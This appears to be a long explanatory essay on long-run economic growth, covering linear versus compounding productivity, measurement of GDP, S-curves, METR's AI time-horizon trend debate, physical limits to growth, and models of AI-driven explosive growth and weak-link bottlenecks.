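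Another objection is that the comparison penalises the exponential model for its assumption about noise, even if it is right about the trend. US TFP growth typically varied by 4.9 percentage points from year to year before the Second World War and by only 1.5 since then. In absolute terms the fluctuations have stayed about the same size, whereas an exponential model with proportional noise assumes that they grow along with TFP. This probably accounts for a good part of the additive model's advantage in the postwar data, but not all of it, because the errors of 0.26 and 0.40 are based only on the central forecasts and don't depend on how much noise each model assumed.

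The other countries add less evidence than it might seem, because Taiwan, South Korea and much of postwar Europe were catching up with the United States. Countries that are catching up slow down as they get closer, however productivity is growing in the leading economies. That leaves mainly the American record, which contains only about twelve separate ten-year periods since 1900, and whether growth looks exponential or linear depends heavily on the periods after 1970.

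When Philippon removes the contribution of education, the yearly step in the US business sector falls from 2.8% of the 1947 level to 2.1%, with signs of a slight decline over time. He acknowledges that future steps could be smaller if the twentieth century's gains in schooling can't be repeated. Jones and colleagues have strong evidence against steady compounding over the past half-century, but they accept that they can't rule out models that curve upward less sharply than an exponential.

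### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The number of researchers has risen enormously while the yearly increase in TFP has stayed about the same, so each researcher now seems to contribute less to that increase. Philippon says that additive growth doesn't resolve this.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the problem in particular industries. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth in some result divided by the number of researchers it takes. For computer chips, the result is the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017),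 which covered an early version of the work.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, measured by the yields of crops such as corn and soybeans, and in medicine, using measures including new drugs and the years of life that research saves. In each case research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, adds evidence from other work and reaches largely the same conclusion.

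Alexey Guzey and co-authors object that this conclusion depends on measuring progress by percentage growth. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for forty years, the number engineers add each year grows about a millionfold. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold over that period, so by this measure each researcher became about 58,000 times as productive.

Both calculations are correct. Counting transistors exaggerates progress because each one does far less for its owner today than in 1971, but technology need not deliver a constant percentage gain per researcher either. Compounding depends on whether a fixed research effort can produce a constant percentage gain, and the two sides hardly disagree about that. Bloom and colleagues show that it hasn't, and Guzey's group thinks nobody should have expected it to. Chips did improve exponentially, but the industry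 needed an ever larger workforce to achieve this.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research, and that a firm's patents predict its productivity growth about as well as they did four decades ago. The productivity growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the slowdown comes from something other than research. Whether they are a fair measure is debatable, because firms can patent more without inventing more.

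### What do the 2026 figures show?

Recent American productivity growth looks faster than Philippon's straight line would suggest. According to official data reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Adding the same amount to business-sector TFP each year would imply growth of only about 1.3% a year by now, so output per hour has risen about 6% more since 2019 than the straight line predicts.

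It is too early to call this a break. Output per hour is an imperfect guide to TFP because extra capital can also raise it. The figures also keep changing. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its growth rate for the period since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it had overestimated hours worked. In November, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), the bureau revised annual growth up to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Philippon calculates that someone tracking British data at the time would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850.

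Economists attribute only a small part of recent productivity gains to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, though they still expect large and lasting effects later. 冯 (2026) reports the views of two other economists in a Chinese news article, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, puts AI's contribution since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point in total, out of cumulative growth of around 14%. Ilian Mihov says that TFP did not drive the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 at all, and that by his calculations it has fallen in 2026.

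Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. Most have not adopted AI on any significant scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and have gained a great deal. This fits *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives which finds that adoption is widespread but shallow and that measured gains lag behind perceived ones. If the other companies learn what the successful tenth know, productivity should rise even without better models. Furman expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, and he rejects forecasts of 10%.

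The statistics are poorly suited to settling this soon. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) explains that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its effects from differences between industries. Economists also disagree about how large those effects will eventually be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that the tasks AI can do add up to very large gains, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks the potential gains are massive.

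### Is GDP the right thing to measure?

All the evidence so far for both linear and exponential growth depends on real GDP, because economists calculate TFP from it. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that even perfectly measured real GDP can't show how far technology has advanced.

Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of the quantities of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and produces 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. Once people spend half their money on music, measured growth is 3%. As food becomes more plentiful, people value extra food less, so they spend an ever larger share on music and growth falls towards 1%. GDP ends up lower than it would have been without the string quartet,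 even though people have just as much food and have music as well.

If the musicians then disappeared, GDP would fall again. The economy would produce only food, and just as much of it as if music had never existed, but its GDP would be lower. So GDP depends on how an economy reached its current state as well as on what it can now produce. Trammell shows that this problem goes away only if everyone has the same tastes and rich people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions as poor people. These conditions clearly don't hold.

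He accepts that richer countries are generally better places to live and that GDP usually rises as life improves. But he argues that, of two possible futures, the one with more new goods could have slower measured growth and still be the better one to live in. Research effort spread over more products may improve each one more slowly, and new products often start out expensive and scarce.

Shifts in spending towards newer goods could explain some of the straight line in TFP. In one of Trammell's examples, each good becomes cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, but people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, and measured growth stays constant. Books work a little like this, since anyone can have unlimited digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* and readers spend their money on new books instead. So technology could accelerate without GDP or TFP accelerating.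 Trammell tentatively suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

The objection applies equally to the compounding argument, which often relies on ratios of GDP per person. A society with three times the measured income of another need not have three times the technology, or have taken the better route to get there. Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP. He would measure how well off people are using interest rates and the value people place on staying alive. He would use energy consumption to measure how quickly humanity is using up the resources of the universe.

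## Do technologies level off, and must growth as a whole do so?

Many technologies spread or improve along S-curves. The logistic curve, with level y, ceiling K and early growth rate r, has this rate of change:

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

An epidemic works roughly this way. The term r · y is ordinary compounding, because more infected people cause more new infections. The term in brackets is the share of the population still uninfected. As it shrinks, more of each patient's contacts have already had the disease. Absolute growth peaks at the *inflection point*, when y is half of the ceiling, K. If r is 10% a year, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 44 years, however high the ceiling is.

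Refrigerator sales slow for the same reason once nearly every home has one. Performance can also reach a physical limit. An incandescent bulb gives about 15 lumens of light per watt and the best LED lamps about 200, but no light source can exceed 683, and the limit for white light is lower. Lighting has become more than ten times as efficient and can improve by at most another factor of 3.4. An engineer could have calculated this limit long before any slowdown appeared in the data.

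The airspeed record levelled off for a different reason. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes how three or four generations of engine technology, starting with propellers, raised the record in turn. Each improved until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976 because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor. Physics allows higher speeds, since rockets go much faster.

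Whether a technology has reached a plateau can depend on the measure. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Solar power has not levelled off by most measures, but its share of electricity generation must eventually follow something like an S-curve because it can't exceed 100%.

### Can S-curves add up to exponential growth?

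Suppose each new technology multiplies performance by ten and then levels off, and a successor arrives every twenty years. Performance then grows by an average of 12% a year for as long as successors keep arriving. This exponential growth depends on each technology multiplying performance. If each added the same amount instead, performance would rise in a straight line, as American productivity seems to have done since the Second World War.

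Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a related theorem. They multiply k S-curves together, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

where x is time and σ is a standard S-curve rising from 0 to 1. Before the first inflection point the product grows like e^(kx). After the last it stays between a quarter and one. In between it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

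They describe progress as continuing exponentially until the last inflection point, but the formula gives a growth rate of about k − x/α, which falls by one whenever another component levels off. With five components, it falls from 5 to 4 to 3 and so on to zero, because all five are growing from the start and no new ones appear. Steady exponential growth requires new technologies to replace the old ones, so the past success of a series is a good reason to expect more growth only if there are more technologies to come.

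### Why is a plateau hard to foresee?

The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves that start at 1 and have the same initial growth rate.

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 23 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 300 | 75 | 231 |

If a quantity starts at 1 and rises about tenfold, measurement errors of 10% would be enough to hide whether it has a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 or none. There can also be little warning before growth slows. If the quantity doubles every four months at first, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 goes from 9.2 to its inflection point at 50 in about thirteen months.

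Forecasters have often predicted plateaus too early. Alexander cites the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly forecast that growth in solar installation was about to level off, and the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates were about to slow. But he lists only mistakes in this direction. Someone who extrapolated the airspeed record in 1970, or American energy use per person, would also have been badly wrong.

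Alexander recommends Lindy's law when nobody understands the process behind a trend. This rule of thumb predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that is T years old has a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t years. He dates the current trend in AI to 2019, which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. The result depends on the start date chosen, and the rule is a poor substitute for knowing the cause of a trend, as an engineer in 1970 who understood jet engines would have made a better forecast without it.

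### The dispute over AI task lengths

The best-known recent argument over an S-curve concerns a graph of time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a software task as the time skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes and GPT-5's a little over two hours.

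METR first found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives figures for a revised set of tasks, with a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days from 2023 onwards, which looks like acceleration. However, in February 2026 Ge and colleagues at the Wharton business school fitted a logistic curve to METR's earlier data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

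A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so their fit put the ceiling at no more than about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's horizon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but even the bottom of the interval is above the ceiling. Cotra, who works at METR and expected exponential growth, also guessed too low. In January her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but the record rose from about five hours to twelve within weeks.

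The logistic curve had fitted the earlier data well, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. An error of half an hour is trivial for a model with a ten-hour horizon and enormous for one with a ten-second horizon, and only the logarithmic measure reflects this difference. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and consider both a plateau and exponential growth plausible.

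Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its ability to reason step by step before answering. The inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. By late November this forecast was also doing badly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a separate METR investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October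 2025.

The old data could not have shown whether growth would level off. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results, and all four fit about equally well. One is exponential, two can grow faster than exponentially, and one levels off. The exponential reaches a horizon of one working month around September 2028 and the fastest curve around November 2027, while the one that levels off almost never reaches it. METR likewise says it did not fit a logistic curve because, when the data come only from the early part of the curve, tiny changes in them produce wildly different ceilings.

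More precise measurement would help, but long tasks are hard to time. METR's revised set (2026) had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By May it warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What is the AI graph measuring?

A measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate, can level off while the technology keeps improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents' estimated success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That rate can double only once more before it nears 100%, but the agents could keep improving on longer tasks. A graph of success rates would therefore show an S-curve, while a graph of time horizons, which have no upper limit, might show an exponential.

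Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the graph may exaggerate how much models improved as their horizons rose from two to thirty minutes.

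Ramez Naam objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal company data to find that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by only five or six doublings, so his more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks from June to October. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to economic growth even while it continues.

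METR's November tests suggest where the slow areas might be. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but such training is more difficult when success is slow to appear or hard to define.

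### How long could the whole economy keep growing?

Airspeed levelled off without stopping economic growth, because people went on to improve other things. So S-curves in single technologies don't prove that the economy has a ceiling. The stronger argument for a ceiling is that physical resources are finite, and exponential growth uses up even enormous resources quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Limits to growth*, a 2009 blog post. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his figures. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years. If that continued for ten thousand years, it would double 667 times and grow by a factor of about 10^200. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and contains most of the matter within a million light years. Each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's, or about 10^140 people at today's standard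 of living.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, uses 2% growth instead, because catch-up growth in poor countries can't raise the world average forever. At that rate, the economy doubles every 35 years and is about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Each atom in the galaxy would have to support more than one economy the size of today's, and 8,200 years isn't long enough to travel beyond the galaxy. If output doubled every year, it would pass the same limit in less than 250 years.

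Growth would run out of energy before it ran out of atoms. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

On Earth, heat would be a problem much earlier. People use about 20 trillion watts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 2% a year, after about 230 years this heat would add as much energy to the climate as doubling carbon dioxide does. After about 440 years it would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the Earth's surface would have to reach about 70°C to radiate both away. The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam find that even with growth of about 1% a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. Solar power adds less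 heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but its supply can't exceed the sunlight that arrives.

Moving industry into space would avoid the heat problem but not the limit on travel. A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light can reach a volume proportional to t³ after t years. That volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so within it the rate would soon fall to nearer 2/t. If output depends on resources in the long run, it can keep growing for a very long time, but not exponentially.

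### Does economic value need matter?

Many economists would reply that growth means getting more value from resources rather than using more of them. Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, argues that growth often means using fewer resources, so a finite planet is not in itself a reason for growth to stop. For example, American energy use per person has not risen since about 1970, while income per person has more than doubled.

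This is a good reply for the next century or two, but it gets harder to believe over longer periods. If energy use stayed constant, 2% annual growth would require each unit of energy to produce about 20,000 times as much value after 500 years and 400 million times as much after a thousand. Lighting can't contribute much, since its efficiency can rise only another 3.4 times. Most of the increase would have to come from people valuing new things far more than they value anything today.

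The economist Bryan Caplan thought they might. In his reply to Hanson (Econlib, 2009), he imagines a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual reality machine, inside which the person can have whatever he thinks of. Hanson doubts that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, would be worth so much more to people than improvements in their real lives.

A gamble shows how demanding Caplan's reply has to be. If a life in the machine were worth 10^100 ordinary lives, someone should give up an ordinary life for a one-in-10^90 chance of it, because the gamble would be worth ten billion ordinary lives on average. Almost everyone would refuse. They might be wrong, but their refusal is evidence that the value of a single life has a ceiling below such numbers.

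Even an extremely generous valuation postpones the limit by surprisingly little. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines a perfect year of life and finds that 2% annual growth would require the equivalent of one such year per atom after about 9,150 years, only 950 years later than his original limit. At that rate, making every atom a million times as valuable adds about 700 years.

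New ideas might also let growth continue, because Romer's point about chemical recipes applies even more strongly to arrangements of atoms. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and just choosing which to keep and which to remove gives 2^(10^50) arrangements. But the best arrangement found may improve very slowly as the search goes on. If the value of arrangements follows a bell curve, the best of a million random tries is about five standard deviations above average, and the best of a trillion only about seven. A distribution in which extreme values are much more common would give much larger gains, and nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth.

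Measured GDP could keep growing after all of these limits are reached. If spending keeps shifting towards newer goods, as in Trammell's examples, a statistical office might go on reporting 2% growth long after technology had stopped improving much. But what people can physically do must level off. Unless the value of experience has no upper limit, so must how much a given stock of resources can do for them.

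### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them. A civilisation that has done so has reached technological maturity. The conjecture gives no date for this, and it allows a mature civilisation to keep growing by settling new places, such as other star systems, because maturity limits only what people know how to do.

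Bostrom's conjecture is plausible because a capability that nobody develops this century can still be developed in the next. But aircraft speed shows that a field can stop short of what is possible when the next step costs more than anyone will pay. The conjecture, however, covers only important capabilities, and half a century without a faster aircraft is short compared with thousands of years. A permanent ban or loss of interest could still leave something undiscovered, so the plateau a society reaches depends partly on its choices.

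### How high is the ceiling?

The table shows how long growth at three rates would take to reach several limits, not counting travel time. These times assume that output rises in proportion to energy or matter, because no one knows how much value people could get from a given amount of energy.

| Limit | Multiple of today | Years at 2% | Years at 5% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 440 | 180 | 33 |
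| The sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,550 | 630 | 120 |
| The output of all stars in the galaxy | 2 × 10^24 | 2,830 | 1,150 | 210 |
| Today's world economy for each atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 8,140 | 3,300 | 610 |

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the last two limits are out of reach at any of these growth rates, because growth would have to slow while ships were still travelling. The sun's output is the largest resource people could use without travelling between stars. It would allow the economy to grow twenty-trillion-fold even if people produced no more from each unit of energy than they do now. If they produced a thousand times as much, the time to reach this limit at 2% growth would rise from about 1,550 years to 1,900.

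The inputs to AI are growing fast enough to reach physical limits much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If training runs started at 100 megawatts and their computation grew at that rate, with no improvement in chips, they would need the sun's entire output after about 28 years. Chips a million times as efficient would postpone this by about nine years.

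Better software adds to the growth in hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better training methods and later refinements make computation about nine times as effective each year, and that the combined effect is like increasing computation more than thirtyfold a year. Software has no such simple energy limit, though any given ability presumably needs some minimum amount of computation. The growth in AI's inputs must therefore slow within decades, but AI could become far more capable before then.

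This leaves a lot of room for compounding. Karnofsky expects growth to stagnate, accelerate or collapse before it meets these limits, because growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old. By Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted 200 years has about a 12% chance of lasting another 1,500. If TFP instead keeps rising in a straight line, as it has since the war, output per hour would still curve upward, because workers would also get more capital. But output per hour would take about 53,000 years to rise 6,000-fold, compared with 440 years at a steady 2%.

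## Would advanced AI make growth compound faster?

Growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century, but world growth has accelerated over the past ten thousand years. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900, as Davidson reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer.

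AI could restore the loop, because an economy can build machine workers regardless of how many children people have. If AI could do nearly all human work, including research, higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson calls growth in world output *explosive* when it exceeds 30% a year, which is fast enough to double output in under three years.

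Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. A simple curve fitted to the long-run data reaches infinite output by 2047, which nobody should take literally. In the survey of economists he examines, every respondent thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI. He also thinks stagnation is quite possible, because growth in the number of researchers is likely to slow.

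### How strong must the loop be?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out the condition for growth to accelerate. They suppose that machines can do every job and write output as

Y = A · K^β

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If the stock of machines rises by 1%, output rises by β percent. Research improves technology, but with diminishing returns. If a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises A by r percent, growth accelerates when

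r + β > 1

Doubling both machines and research effort multiplies output by 2^(r+β). If that factor is more than two, the economy can then more than double both, so its growth rate keeps rising.

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, using Bloom and colleagues' figures on research productivity. β is only about 0.3 today because workers can't be built as machines can, so doubling machines and research would raise output about 1.5-fold. If AI could fully replace people, doubling the machines would double the work done. β would then be 1, and doubling machines and research would raise output 2.5-fold. Growth would still accelerate if a shortage of land held β down to 0.7.

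With r this low, though, the loop raises the growth rate only slowly. An economy growing at 3% would have to become more than a thousand times larger before its growth rate reached 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument gives a quicker route that needs no further technological progress. If machine workers are cheap enough, an economy can expand its workforce very fast by investing in them. Erdil and Besiroglu assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and estimate that hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy could grow by 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output, which is about the share that Western countries have often saved.

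The result depends heavily on the price of a machine worker. If each cost $50,000, the economy would have to invest 46% of its output. The calculation assumes that equipment wears out slowly. If all machines lost a fifth of their value each year, the necessary investment at the original price would rise from a fifth of output to a third. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that software uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

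Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They complain that many objections aren't quantified. An energy shortage, for instance, will certainly limit growth eventually, but it prevents explosive growth only if it takes effect before the growth rate reaches 30%.

### Could AI research run away on its own?

AI research might accelerate well before AI could do everything else. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software lets a company run more of these artificial researchers on the same chips, and they write even better software. Researchers call this acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*.

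With the number of chips fixed, the loop explodes only if r for software is above 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually more than doubles the quality of the software. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months after full automation. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r for software | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
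| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% less time | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 29% less time | 1.7 years |

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make runaway self-improvement unlikely. Good ideas get harder to find, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess programs.

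The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, those odds grow exponentially. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. In every row of the table, software becomes harder to improve as it gets better, but in the last two rows the number of artificial researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

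Thorstad's argument therefore needs r for software to be below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers working on it has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. But those researchers also had far more chips for their experiments each year. If the extra chips caused some of the improvement, r is lower than the comparison suggests, and perhaps below 1.

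Another obstacle is that some research has to happen in sequence. A thousand researchers can't finish ten years of experiments in a week if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could hold back an explosion even where returns to research are high enough to cause one. Suppose r is 1.25 but doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output at any moment by only 41%. The ten doublings would then take 3.7 years instead of 2.9.

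Growth can explode even if software doesn't pass the threshold alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. Better software might help to design better chips, for example, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a *singularity*, the point at which the equations give infinite output.

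Economists are most sceptical about the step from software to the whole economy. Ord also notes that self-improvement could matter a lot without exploding. In the row where r is 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better in twelve years.

### Why might weak links slow everything down?

Until AI can do every task, the economy will depend on tasks that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these *weak links*. (This is Charles Jones, who wrote *Growth and Ideas*.) They assume that tasks are complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, output is

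1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. This is like a journey in stages. The times for the stages add up, and an infinitely fast plane would still leave passengers waiting at the airport.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

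If σ is 0.5 and the freed tasks are worth 10% of output, output rises by about 11%. The table gives the multiple of today's output for other cases.

| Share of output freed | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 33% (half of all pay) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the third row to represent the automation of all cognitive work. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited free supply of cognitive work would increase the size of the economy by less than a fifth.

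These figures are too low as forecasts because they leave out what the people who used to do the freed tasks would produce in other work. If all the released workers and machines could do the remaining tasks equally well, freeing 10% of output at σ = 0.5 would yield a gain of 23% instead of 11%, and automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would yield 78%. The true gains are probably between the lower and higher figures, because few accountants, for example, would be equally good at an electrician's work. Even the higher figures are finite, one-time gains.

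The estimate of σ matters more, as the last row of the table shows. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ for individual tasks should be lower still, because those studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. Computers offer a more direct test. The share of US business income spent on computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing became cheaper. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

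### What would have happened without automation?

Jones and Tonetti apply the same model to the past. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. At any given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The main benefit of automation was to move work from people to machines, which improved faster.

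They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. As machines improved, the tasks they already did would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, while the tasks left to people would have made up nearly all of the economy's costs.

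The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It also depends on how many tasks people automated and when. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge whether machines did them in each decade, a method they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the evidence for their account of past growth.

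### When would the last weak links go?

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of the future in which automation leads to further automation. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the first case, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060.

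The slow simulation is closer to explosive growth than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate the overall strength of the feedback, Φ, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode without population growth. Φ is 0.95 in this simulation and 2.06 in the second. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that economic growth would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Weak links therefore affect both how soon growth accelerates and by how much.

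The fast simulation already looks too fast. Its growth rate starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030, while output per hour in the United States has grown by only 2.2% a year since 2019. That doesn't rule out a later explosion in growth, but AI would have to spread much more quickly than it has so far to match the simulation's dates.

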